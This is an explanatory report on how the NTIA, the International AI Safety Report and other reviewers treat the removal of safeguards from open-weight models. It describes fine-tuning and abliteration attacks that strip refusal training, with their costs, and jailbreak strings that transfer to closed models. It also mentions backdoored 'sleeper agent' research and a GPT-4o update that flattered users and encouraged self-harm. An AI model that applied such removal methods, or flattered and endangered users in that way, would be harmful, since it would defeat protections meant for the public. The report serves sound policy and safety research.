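# How Government Reviews Treat the Removal of Safeguards from Open-Weight AI Models

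## What safeguards an open-weight model has, and why they can be removed

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, for anyone to download and run. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Developers train many of these models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, much as they train the closed models they keep on their own servers. But anyone who has the weights can change them, and people regularly do so to stop the refusals. Since 2024, several official bodies have had to decide how to treat this: the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president; the experts who write the International AI Safety Report; the drafters of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI; and government testers in the United States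 and Britain. Their conclusions depend on a few technical facts.

A model's weights are the numbers it uses to calculate a response to a prompt. The background chapter of NTIA's 2024 report explains that developers set these numbers through training, in which they feed the model large amounts of text and adjust the weights until the outputs serve their objective. Everything the model has learned, including French grammar, organic chemistry and the tendency to decline certain requests, is stored in the same numbers, so there is no separate file of safety rules that a developer could lock before publishing the rest.

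Publishing a model's weights does not make it fully open source. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that most open-weight releases leave out the training data and the training process. People can alter a finished model without either. Altering a model also takes far less knowledge, money and computing power than building one from scratch, which is a large part of why open weights are useful to honest people too.

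### Two kinds of safeguard

Model-level safeguards are trained into the weights. After the initial training on text, the developer trains the model again, using human or AI judgements of which answers are safe, until it tends to refuse harmful requests. System-level safeguards sit outside the weights and include filters that screen prompts and answers, teams that monitor usage, and bans on abusive accounts. A company that runs a closed model has both kinds, and its users can reach the model only through an interface the company controls.

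Anyone who downloads an open-weight model becomes its host, and system-level safeguards such as filters work only if the host keeps them running. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a survey published in a machine-learning journal in March, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) consider filters well worth releasing alongside a model but trivial for its users to disable. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, took the same view in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* in August 2025. They noted that filters can prevent accidental harm, stop unsophisticated users and give other developers something to build into their products. A firm that puts an open-weight model inside a homework app, for example, will probably keep the filter.

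Monitoring and bans also disappear, because the developer no longer sees the prompts. The developer also can't fix faults in copies that other people hold. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have done this for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month when their survey appeared. A developer can publish a corrected version of an open-weight model, but the people running the old one have to choose to install it.

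Taking the files off Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, slows their spread but doesn't end it. Users can pass copies to one another, and the French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. NTIA adds that very large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, so a model's size affects how much a legal takedown request can achieve. Such requests are less effective for a model that fits on a private machine.

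The only safeguards left after release are those inside the weights. Tse and colleagues judge that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies at that point, and so the remaining risk depends largely on whether it survives what the new owners do to the model.

### Removing a safeguard, and getting round one

A model's training to refuse certain requests often does not survive fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of new data. Businesses routinely fine-tune models for ordinary purposes, such as improving their grasp of a regional language or of a firm's own documents. The same technique can teach a model to comply with requests it used to refuse. Tse and colleagues cite findings that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data sometimes weakens refusals unintentionally.

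A second technique, abliteration, edits the weights to suppress refusal without ordinary retraining. It relies on the discovery that refusal depends heavily on one identifiable pattern in the model's internal activity. Thinking Machines, the American developer of the Inkling models, lists this discovery in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026) among the reasons for regarding refusal safeguards as shallow. It concludes that refusal "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard" in an open-weight release.

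*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reports an early experiment in removing safeguards from what was then the most capable open-weight model. Meta had put a great deal of work into the model's safety training, but the fine-tuning that undid it cost less than $200. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests. The fine-tuned version refused 5 and did as well as the original on two tests of general ability. The $200 figure is now mainly of historical interest, since models and prices have both changed, but the experiment showed early on that removing safety training costs far less than adding it.

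Removing a model's safeguards is different from jailbreaking it, which means using a prompt to get an answer the model would normally refuse, without changing its weights. Jailbreaks also work on closed models, including heavily protected ones, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) and many others have observed. Defenders of open release often make this point, which is fair but limited. A jailbreak has to work each time it is used, and the company running a closed model can block the prompt and close the user's account, whereas safeguards need to be removed only once for every copy of the altered model to lack them. Lermen and colleagues found that, on one set of test requests, the original Llama 2-Chat models still refused between 35 and 55 per cent of the time when given a simple jailbreak, while the altered models rarely refused even without one.

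Researchers have also stripped safeguards from closed models that some companies let customers fine-tune through a paid service. The company still holds the weights, though, so it can watch what customers do and withdraw their access.

Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so only well-resourced groups can alter them themselves. Once one of these groups posts its altered version, however, an ordinary user only needs to download it. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion piece by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, reports thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" models on Hugging Face, and hundreds of altered versions of gpt-oss since its release in August 2025. Casper and colleagues also put the number of models fine-tuned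 to disable safeguards in the thousands.

### How much tampering a safeguard withstands

Tamper resistance is the effort it takes to remove a safeguard from a model whose weights the attacker holds. Researchers often measure it in fine-tuning steps, each of which makes one small adjustment to the weights. According to Casper and colleagues, inventors of new defences often report that these withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but the best result that outside testers have confirmed is several hundred steps. This seems to be partly because inventors harden a model against a narrow class of attacks and other people then try different ones. Defences that last longer also tend to damage the model's fluency and general knowledge.

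*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses a common method to compare how well open-weight models resist tampering. It tested 21 models, five of them with added defences, against nine forms of tampering, and searched for the most harmful settings for each pairing. It counted a result only if the altered model kept at least 90 per cent of its original score on a test of general ability, because tampering can also damage a model so much that its compliance is of little use. All 21 models failed against at least one form of tampering. In its worst case, each scored more than 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rates how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests. None of the models has more than about 8 billion weights, which is small by the standards of 2026, so the exact scores may not carry over to the largest models, but the general result probably will.

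Developers have published little about how they address the removal of safeguards. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation for ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 and six image and video generators. None of the developers reported training for tamper resistance, and only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing the effects of tampering. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have done work they did not document. Thinking Machines has since published a similar test for its Inkling models.

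Enough fine-tuning on enough data can remove any of these safeguards, and no one in this literature claims otherwise. The realistic aim is therefore to make removal burdensome. It is an open question whether researchers can make it burdensome enough, since even an attack of several thousand steps may cost only tens of dollars.

### Refusing and not knowing

Several of the official reviews rely on the distinction between a model that refuses to do something and one that is unable to do it. Refusal training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that likened the effect of fine-tuning to a thin wrapper around abilities that persist underneath. Undoing the refusal training makes those abilities available again but adds no new ones, so a model that never learned to do a task will still fail at it.

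*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes two alterations that OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss. The team first disabled the model's refusals, which fell to nearly zero with no loss of general ability, and then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. On one written biology test, the version meant for release had scored zero because it refused the questions, while the altered model ended up above the human experts. An assessor who tested only the released version would therefore have been badly misled about what the model knew. At finding errors in laboratory protocols, the altered model stayed below the experts even after extra training aimed at that skill. For the second alteration, the team assumed an adversary with real technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars,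 far more than $200.

Because it is so hard to block access to knowledge a model already has, a developer might try to keep that knowledge out of its training. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch after removing documents on hazardous biology, between 8 and 10 per cent of all documents in the strictest version, and found no loss of unrelated abilities. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning designed to restore the missing knowledge, more than ten times as many as defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid one of the defences added after training.

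This is the most encouraging result in the field, but the researchers acknowledge its limits. They tested only small models. A filtered model could still use hazardous information placed in the prompt, and no defence they tried withstood this combined with fine-tuning. They also doubt that the number of fine-tuning steps required is much of an obstacle, since a person equipped to run a hundred can run thousands. Good data on the forbidden subject is probably harder to obtain, because assembling it takes expertise and money. Filtering also appears to suit precise knowledge better than general behaviour, since removing toxic text from the training data does not reliably give a model that resists producing it.

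OpenAI had less success when it filtered hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss. It cut several biology datasets by about half, yet the model did about as well in biology as a comparable one whose data had not been cut in the same way. The two findings may not conflict, because halving the data on a subject is much milder than trying to remove all of it. Casper and colleagues suspect that the outcome depends on how a developer filters the data, and they leave open whether filtering could work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. A newer line of research, which includes *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026), looks for ways to keep a released model from learning a chosen ability in later training.

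### Marginal risk

A model that no longer refuses any request may still add little danger if people can already get the same help elsewhere. Marginal risk is the additional risk from releasing a model's weights, beyond the risk from closed models, existing technology and models already released. NTIA organised its 2024 analysis around marginal risk and turned the concept into a three-part test.

Developers also compare their models with existing open-weight models when deciding whether to release them. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss, even after they had trained it to be dangerous, did worse overall than OpenAI's closed model o3. In biology, it did about as well as, or slightly better than, existing open-weight models. These results helped OpenAI decide to release it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was not quite even, because they had not trained the rival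 models in the same way. Thinking Machines removed the refusals from Inkling, found that it gave no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than existing open-weight models, and released it too.

The weakness of this reasoning is that the baseline changes with each release. When a developer releases a model because it adds only a little risk, that model becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Tse and colleagues warn that a series of small increases, each acceptable on its own, can add up to a large one.

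## The 2024 NTIA report to the US president

NTIA reviewed open-weight models because of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order set out a long list of AI tasks for federal agencies, and section 4.6 dealt with models whose weights are "widely available". According to the Federal Register (2023), publishing weights can bring substantial innovation benefits and security risks, and the only example given of such a risk is the removal of safeguards. Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to consult the public and send him a report, working through the head of NTIA and in consultation with the Secretary of State. The public consultation had to cover the risks from people fine-tuning these models or removing their safeguards, the benefits to research, and the rules or voluntary measures that might manage both.

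NTIA therefore didn't have to establish that people can remove safeguards, because the order's definition of the models in question already included that assumption.

### A definition that disregards safeguards

The order concerns "dual-use foundation models". These must have at least tens of billions of parameters (another word for weights), be trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, and be useful in a wide range of contexts. They must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that they do. The order's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws for cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception.

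The phrase "could be easily modified" covers a model that refuses dangerous requests on release if someone can easily undo the refusals. It also covers a model that lacks a dangerous ability on release but could easily acquire it. Under the order, a model qualifies even if its developer supplies it with technical safeguards against misuse of the dangerous abilities. The order doesn't define "easily" in terms of money, time or skill, and NTIA copied the definition into its glossary without adding a measure.

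The size requirement has become more outdated. NTIA interpreted it as at least 10 billion parameters, but acknowledged that many capable open-weight models are smaller. The *Recommendations* chapter of its report cites Meta's Llama 3 8B, which did not exist when the order was written. That model is too small to meet the requirement, yet it beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks.

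Companies building models that met the definition could still publish them, but had to tell the government about their training runs, who held the weights and how they protected them, and the results of safety tests. Biden asked only for advice on open release.

### The consultation

NTIA's consultation ran from 21 February to 27 March 2024. In its request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the agency asked whether effective safeguards existed for models whose weights were already public, and what the prospects were for better ones. It also asked whether anyone could regain control of released weights, at what cost and how reliably. Another of its questions, how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, became central to its advice.

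NTIA received 332 responses from companies such as Meta, Google and OpenAI, trade associations, and research and civil-liberties groups. It also held two public events. It based its findings largely on these responses and events, and drew the rest from published research. It did not test any models itself. NTIA released the report on 30 July 2024.

### What NTIA said about removal

Two chapters of NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) discuss the removal of safeguards. In the background chapter, NTIA writes that hostile actors can fine-tune the safeguards out of an open-weight model and distribute the altered copy freely, "ultimately limiting the value of mitigation techniques". In the *Public Safety* chapter, it writes that users can also get around a closed model's safeguards, by jailbreaking the model or fine-tuning it through the developer's own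 service, but that having the weights makes this easier.

A company that runs a closed model can protect its safeguards by screening the data that customers send for fine-tuning and mixing in examples of safe behaviour. NTIA concluded that these protections do not reliably work once the weights are public. The developer may not learn that someone has altered the model unless that person posts the result, and nobody can realistically reverse the release.

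NTIA treats two kinds of safeguard as one. Its examples of what people remove are all system-level safeguards: content filters, lists of forbidden words and topics, and "prompt shields" that block attempted jailbreaks. But one of the studies it cites removed refusal training, which is a model-level safeguard. NTIA's conclusion is right for both kinds, but they need different remedies. A better filter won't stop a malicious host, who can simply remove it, but weights that are harder to retrain might slow that host down.

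### The evidence in the endnotes

NTIA's claims about safeguard removal are more reliable than its citations for them. NTIA states that adversaries can fine-tune safeguards away and redistribute the model, but neither of the two sources it cites in endnote 18 shows anyone removing a safeguard by fine-tuning.

One is a news story in The Verge about LLaMA, the language model that Meta shared with approved researchers and government organisations in early 2023. Someone leaked it to the message board 4chan, and Fortune (2023) reported that anyone could then download it, tamper with it and deploy it. The leak is good evidence that weights spread once they are public, but it is not evidence of how easily safeguards can be removed.

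The other is *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared, and found that later safety training failed to remove the misbehaviour. This is nearly the reverse of what NTIA needed to support its claim that safe behaviour does not survive harmful training. The paper does suggest a different danger, that someone could plant faults in an open-weight model that later users would struggle to train out.

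NTIA cites a suitable reference elsewhere, in endnotes 33 and 37. It is *BadLlama*, a 2023 paper by Gade and colleagues, who removed the safety features of Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200 while keeping the model's performance. Besides their work on the 70B version, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of an instruction-following version of Mixtral.

The $200 figure was out of date by the month NTIA published it. *Badllama 3* (2024), from July of that year, reports removing the safety training from Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes for under $2.50, and from the 8B version in five minutes for under 50 cents. Newer methods cut those times to 30 minutes and one minute, respectively. Removing it from the 8B version on a free Google service took half an hour. After doing this once, an attacker can share a file of less than 100 megabytes that removes the refusals from anyone else's copy of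 the model.

NTIA bases its claim that closed-model protections do not carry over on Seger and colleagues (2023), *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (endnote 40). The paper supports this claim with analysis rather than an experiment, but the claim hardly needs one, since a company can inspect the data only when customers use its own service. The paper is also the main source in endnote 37 for the stripping of filters. Seger and colleagues report, based on what technical researchers told them, that deleting a single line of code disables the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion. They consider it harder to make a model more dangerous than it was before its safety training, because this takes a suitable dataset, computing power, and expertise.

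In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, cited in endnotes 19 and 39, Zhan and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to undo the safety training of GPT-4, a closed model. With only 340 examples they succeeded up to 95 per cent of the time, and the altered model roughly kept its scores on standard benchmarks. NTIA correctly cites this to show that closed models are vulnerable too. However, the result also weakens the contrast NTIA was drawing, because Zhan and colleagues removed the protections even though OpenAI held the weights and could inspect the data.

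NTIA warns that work on open-weight models can expose closed models to attack, and cites Seger and colleagues in endnote 41 as support. They describe how researchers used the weights of Llama 2 and Vicuna, another open model, to generate strings of characters that make a model comply with harmful requests. The same strings worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude. The strings jailbreak a model rather than remove its safeguards, but they do support NTIA's point.

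Two references are hard to explain. Endnote 37 includes a 2005 article on the reliability and security of open-source software, which is far too old to be evidence about language models. In endnote 38, NTIA supports its claim that altered models are difficult to monitor by citing a study on a different subject, AI and the planning of biological attacks, by the research organisation RAND.

Endnote 42 describes a possible defence, in which a developer weakens a model's ability to produce dangerous information before publishing the weights. It cites two 2024 papers on "unlearning", which means training a finished model to lose selected knowledge. NTIA said only that this "may work", because no one yet knew how well the various safeguards compared. Casper and colleagues surveyed outside tests of such defences and found that this caution was justified.

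The only direct evidence in these endnotes that refusal training can be removed from an open-weight model is a single paper on one 13-billion-parameter model. Later work has repeatedly confirmed the result, so the conclusion holds despite the sparse citations.

In endnote 46, NTIA also cites a comment from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security about Evo, an open-weight model that works with DNA, RNA and proteins. Less than a month after Evo's release, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The Center argued that when a model's weights are public, the developer's decision to leave out a dangerous ability is "far from final". It did not claim that anything dangerous came of the fine-tuning.

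### Why removability did not lead to restrictions

Because of its test of marginal risk, NTIA advised against restricting open weights, even though it accepted that safeguards can be removed easily and permanently. It counted a risk as marginal, and so as a reason for rules aimed specifically at open-weight models, only if the risk met three conditions.

1. The risk must differ in size between open-weight and closed dual-use models.
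2. It must be greater than the risk from technology other than AI, such as search engines, and from AI models outside the order's definition.
3. It must come from future open-weight models, over and above those already released.

The argument that safeguard removal adds risk is strongest when open-weight models are compared with closed ones, because NTIA concluded that removal is easier for someone who has the weights. It did not know how much easier, and for weapons information it said the gap between jailbreaking a future closed model and altering an open-weight one was unclear.

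The case for restriction mostly failed when NTIA compared open-weight models with other technology. NTIA stated that no current model, open or closed, offered any "uplift" on CBRN tasks, meaning help beyond what people could find on the Internet. If so, a person who removed the safeguards gained very little. NTIA was less definite about cyberattacks. It noted that Llama 2 may have helped attackers steal employees' login details, but also that hacking tools such as Metasploit were already free online and that hackers might not bother to switch.

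NTIA stated the CBRN finding more strongly than its evidence allowed. The endnote to the finding gives only a possible counterexample, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold, and no supporting study. Earlier in the same chapter, NTIA wrote that it "remains unclear" how the weapons information from open-weight models compares with what closed models and search engines provide. It would have been fairer to say that nobody had shown any uplift from the models of mid-2024.

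The restriction to future models is practical, because a ban can only work on models that have not yet been released. NTIA applied this condition mainly to policies that would limit the release of weights, and added that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to release another. This partly answers the worry that each release makes the next easier to justify, though NTIA offered no way to add up the small increases in risk.

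Release cannot be reversed, and researchers mostly study models that are already public. Evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might therefore appear only after a model with the dangerous ability has been released, when a restriction can no longer do much. NTIA acknowledged this problem but could not eliminate it. Its main proposal is an attempt to get the evidence earlier.

The test also did not cover the clearest harm in the report, which was already happening. People were using open-weight image generators to make child sexual abuse material and fake intimate images of real people. NTIA found that open models lower the barrier to this, and that companies running closed models can restrict it more easily. But these image generators have well under 10 billion parameters, so restrictions on dual-use foundation models would not have applied to them.

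### The arguments over restriction

NTIA considered three approaches: restricting the release of weights, monitoring the risks and being ready to act, and accepting openness and possibly promoting it. The *Policy Approaches* chapter gives the arguments for and against each, with commenters' views in the endnotes.

Supporters of restriction argued that it would keep dangerous tools from people who want to adapt them. Limiting models trained on biological data, for example, could make biological weapons harder to produce. The Johns Hopkins Center pointed out that no published study had measured how much a model deliberately trained on material such as the virology literature would help. GitHub, which hosts software and models, said that the evidence on marginal risk did not justify restrictions. Both described the same gap in the research but disagreed about what to do in the meantime. NTIA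 sided with GitHub, saying that restrictions would burden the whole community that builds on open weights and "should require significant evidence of risk".

The dispute over rival states was similar. The United States limits exports of advanced chips to slow the development of military AI elsewhere, and publishing an American model gives other countries some of what those chips would have produced. OpenAI told NTIA that it had disrupted hackers linked to foreign governments who were using ChatGPT, and that keeping the model closed had helped it do so. NTIA also reasoned that if those hackers chose a closed model when open ones were available, restricting open weights would not necessarily have stopped them. Opponents of restrictions added that the risks would persist if other countries kept publishing weights, and that investment and talent might move to those countries.

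Researchers made the strongest practical case for openness. EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models, argued that published weights let far more people work on safety than the few employed by large companies. Databricks, which also releases open models, thought that the greatest risks would come from a ban. Developers could instead give researchers controlled access without publishing the weights, and NTIA wanted to keep that option. Anthony Barrett, who commented as an individual, proposed a staged version, in which a developer first offers controlled access and publishes the weights only if no substantial harm appears over a sufficient period. But a trial that causes no harm with the safeguards on may reveal little about what people will do after removing them.

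Some defenders of open weights appealed to the history of open-source software, where public scrutiny helps people find and fix faults. Seger and colleagues doubt the comparison holds. A software patch usually solves the problem, and automatic updates deliver it to most users, who want it because the fault could hurt them. A safety update to an AI model is often an imperfect fix and typically makes the model do less, so people who liked what the old version did have a reason to keep it. Seger and colleagues call their conclusion tentative because the balance between attack and defence varies with the model and its use. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also distinguished open-source software from AI models in his *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024).

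The Center for Democracy & Technology, Mozilla and the Abundance Institute objected that restricting model weights might violate the First Amendment, since American courts have treated computer source code as protected expression and might treat weights the same way. NTIA countered with an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who denies any general right to distribute weights. NTIA expected a restriction based on what a model can do, such as evade human control, to face fewer legal challenges than one based on what the model expresses, but it left the question to the courts.

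NTIA accepted an argument from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that safety is not a property of a model alone. Making a biological weapon takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as information, so a government can intervene there without restricting the model's weights. NTIA thought this would reduce risk the most in many cases. The argument is much stronger for biological weapons than for cyberattacks, which don't require pathogens or a licensed supplier.

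### Collect evidence, evaluate it and act on it

NTIA recommended that the government not restrict the wide availability of model weights "at this time". It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. A ban would make that evidence harder to gather. NTIA said the government should instead monitor the risks through a continuing three-step programme and keep the option to restrict weights later.

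The report recommends that the government collect evidence by encouraging and standardising audits of foundation models, and by compelling audits where it has the authority and good reason. The audits should include closed models, especially those more capable than any open model. The government should also set criteria for which models need testing before their weights are released, and publish the results as far as possible. It should do its own research and fund research by others. For each risk, it should maintain a file containing one or more indicators, a threshold for each, and a set of possible responses.

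Evaluating the evidence means comparing the indicators with the thresholds. NTIA also wanted definitions that improve on the parameter count by including factors such as a model's training data, measured abilities and number of users. It wanted the government to hire social scientists and lawyers as well as technical staff.

The government would act only if the marginal risks of a class of models substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. The most severe measure on NTIA's list is to keep a model from the public altogether. A milder one would let people use it on the developer's servers but not download it. The government might also require a licence before release, or order websites such as Hugging Face to take down restricted weights. NTIA thought existing export-control law might authorise some of these measures and that Congress could authorise the rest. It also listed measures that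 do not restrict the weights, including limits on dangerous materials and better filters against fraudulent email.

In New America's *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy*, the Open Technology Institute, which campaigns for open technology, welcomed the focus on marginal risk. But the recommendation depended on the government being able to monitor and respond to risks, and NTIA admitted that the government lacked this ability for many of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that President Trump revoked the executive order behind the report on 20 January 2025, less than six months after NTIA published. That was too soon for the order to help build the ability.

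### Leading indicators and the policymaking runway

To address the problem of late evidence, NTIA proposed using leading indicators, which are measurements that help predict what open-weight models will be able to do. The most important one is the performance of the best closed models, since NTIA expected open-weight models to reach similar abilities "within months or years". It called this lag the "policymaking runway". The government would test closed models, and if one crossed a threshold, officials would have until open-weight models caught up to decide what to do. After that, the ability might be impossible to withdraw.

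Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January and open-weight models are eight months behind. The government then has until September to detect the ability, judge how serious it is and impose a restriction. Eight months might be enough under existing export law, but it is very little time for Congress to pass a new law.

Commenters disagreed about how far open models lag behind the leading closed ones. The Center for AI Policy estimated about a year and a half, and the company Unlearn.AI six months to a year. Stability AI, which publishes open models, thought the lag was shrinking. It said an open model took about 28 months to approach OpenAI's GPT-2, but Llama 2 rivalled GPT-3.5 after about eight. Withers expected the lag to grow because of rising costs and secrecy. EleutherAI said the lag depended on funding that a few rich backers could withdraw, and Meta said no general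 estimate was possible. NTIA adopted none of these figures and recommended that the government measure the lag itself, which official testers have since begun to do.

Because safeguards are easy to remove from open-weight models, officials' tests of a closed model can serve as a warning only if its refusals are disabled. This follows from the order's definition, but NTIA did not require it for the testing.

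### A worked example: the weapons matrix

In an appendix, NTIA showed how an agency might connect indicators to responses, using the example of the risk that AI increases the number of people who could make a weapon. Testers would ask how much specialised knowledge a person needs to make the weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to get.

The agency then looks up the answers in a grid. In the version below, "models" means restricting both open weights and access to closed models, for particular classes of model. "Materials" means restricting the physical ingredients. "Fine-tuning" means security controls on how customers can fine-tune closed models through a company's service.

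| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctoral degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or Internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
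| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Do nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

NTIA considers a person with a specialised master's degree who could make a weapon using a language model and ingredients from a specialist supplier that no law restricts. The grid lists this case under "models or materials", meaning the government should consider restricting either one. If it allowed only licensed buyers and sellers to trade in the materials, the same person would fall in the bottom row, where the agency need do nothing more. This applies Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because the risk falls while the weights stay public.

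This solution works only while the models' capabilities stay the same. If a later model could guide a hobbyist through the work, the case would move one column to the left in the grid, and because the materials are already heavily regulated, restricting models would be the only response left. Open-weight models would have to be restricted before release, so an agency that filled in the grid by testing models already on Hugging Face would often get its answer too late.

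NTIA offered the grid as an illustration and did not propose these particular thresholds. The grid does not mention safeguards. Here too, NTIA did not specify whether testers should remove the model's refusals first.

### Research on mitigations

NTIA asked the government to prioritize research on technical and non-technical mitigations for open-weight models. It suggested work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and allowed for other approaches that researchers might identify. The government could fund the research through direct grants, including those of the National AI Research Institutes, or give researchers time on publicly funded computers.

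The NTIA report did not single out tamper resistance as a goal or set a standard for it. It did not propose requiring developers to fine-tune their own models against the safeguards before release and report the results, nor did it propose a number of fine-tuning steps or a sum of money that a safeguard should withstand. There was little basis for choosing a number in early 2024, since by NTIA's own account researchers had a limited understanding of how well different safeguards worked. Developers therefore had no particular reason to make safeguards harder to remove. The executive order's definition counted a model with safeguards the same as one without, and NTIA's thresholds concerned what models could do and who could use them. A developer whose model's refusals took weeks to remove would have been treated the same as one whose model's refusals took five minutes, unless an agency decided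 that the first model was no longer "easily modified".

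## The International AI Safety Report, 2024 to 2026

Unlike NTIA's report, which advised the president on what to do, the International AI Safety Report addresses governments in general and does not recommend policies. Governments commissioned it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 to provide a shared scientific account of general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it.

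Four publications in the International AI Safety Report series are relevant to safeguard removal. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, 2024) came out in May 2024, two months before NTIA's report. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025. A supplement on technical safeguards, *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), came out in November 2025, and the second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), in February 2026.

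### Independent writers and no recommendations

Seventy-five experts contributed to the interim report, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. The British government supplied the secretariat through its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Bengio wrote in his foreword that the government had agreed to give the scientists complete independence. By 2026, more than 100 experts were contributing. The panel comments on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in the report. China, whose developers now publish many of the leading open-weight models, is listed on the 2026 panel. The United States is not listed, although a Commerce Department official sat on the panel in 2024.

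The 2026 edition makes no specific policy recommendations and, according to its disclaimer, does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. A minister can cite it as evidence that safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models, but not as support for a ban, a licensing scheme, or leaving open weights alone. The minister can add that experts nominated by rival governments reviewed the text, but the countries that nominated them have not agreed to the findings.

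So the report is more useful when people dispute the facts than when they agree on the evidence but differ over what to do about it, as GitHub and the Johns Hopkins Center did in NTIA's consultation.

The International AI Safety Report also includes no original tests. It reviews published research, and the 2026 edition covers only work published before December 2025. A government that acts early may adopt measures that don't work, and one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to harm. The report calls this an "evidence dilemma", and NTIA had faced it too.

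### The first two editions

The interim report has technical sections on removing hazardous capabilities from models and on building safeguards into AI systems, but its table of contents lists no separate section on open-weight models. The January 2025 edition has a chapter on them, which *Beyond the Binary* later used to argue that the most advanced open-weight models need their own rules.

The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 describes the release of model weights as permanent, a point that recurs in later editions. Once people can download the weights, there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies", and no way to ensure that every copy receives safety updates. The developer may find misuse difficult or impossible to monitor or mitigate.

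The other is about how to judge the danger. The International AI Safety Report said that a "high-level consensus" had emerged since the interim report in favour of assessing openness by its marginal risk, the test that NTIA had used the previous July. Its definition allows that releasing a model may lower a risk as well as raise it, for example because more researchers can then find the model's flaws. The consensus did not settle how to measure marginal risk.

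### The November 2025 update

The supplement has the most specific statement in the series about how little work it takes to undo a safeguard. It concerns unlearning, which means training a finished model to forget, and which NTIA had said might work. Bengio and colleagues cite six papers for the finding that people can reverse unlearning by fine-tuning the model on fewer than 100 examples.

That figure is at the low end of the published range. O'Brien and colleagues, reviewing much of the same research, report that the best such defences withstand dozens to hundreds of examples, and Casper and colleagues put the best independently confirmed result at several hundred steps. These units differ because one step usually processes a batch of examples. At any of these levels, the defence would not delay a competent attacker for long.

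The update also covers a more direct approach, in which researchers edit a model's internal representation of a concept such as violence or abuse so that the model can no longer use it. Bengio and colleagues note that anyone with the skill to fine-tune the model can often reverse this too. They conclude that technical mitigations for open-weight models "remain immature", citing the survey by Casper and colleagues. Stephen Casper, the survey's lead author, is also in the update's writing group, so the survey and the update are not two independent opinions. Such overlap is common in scientific assessments, where the people who know a small field best usually write about it.

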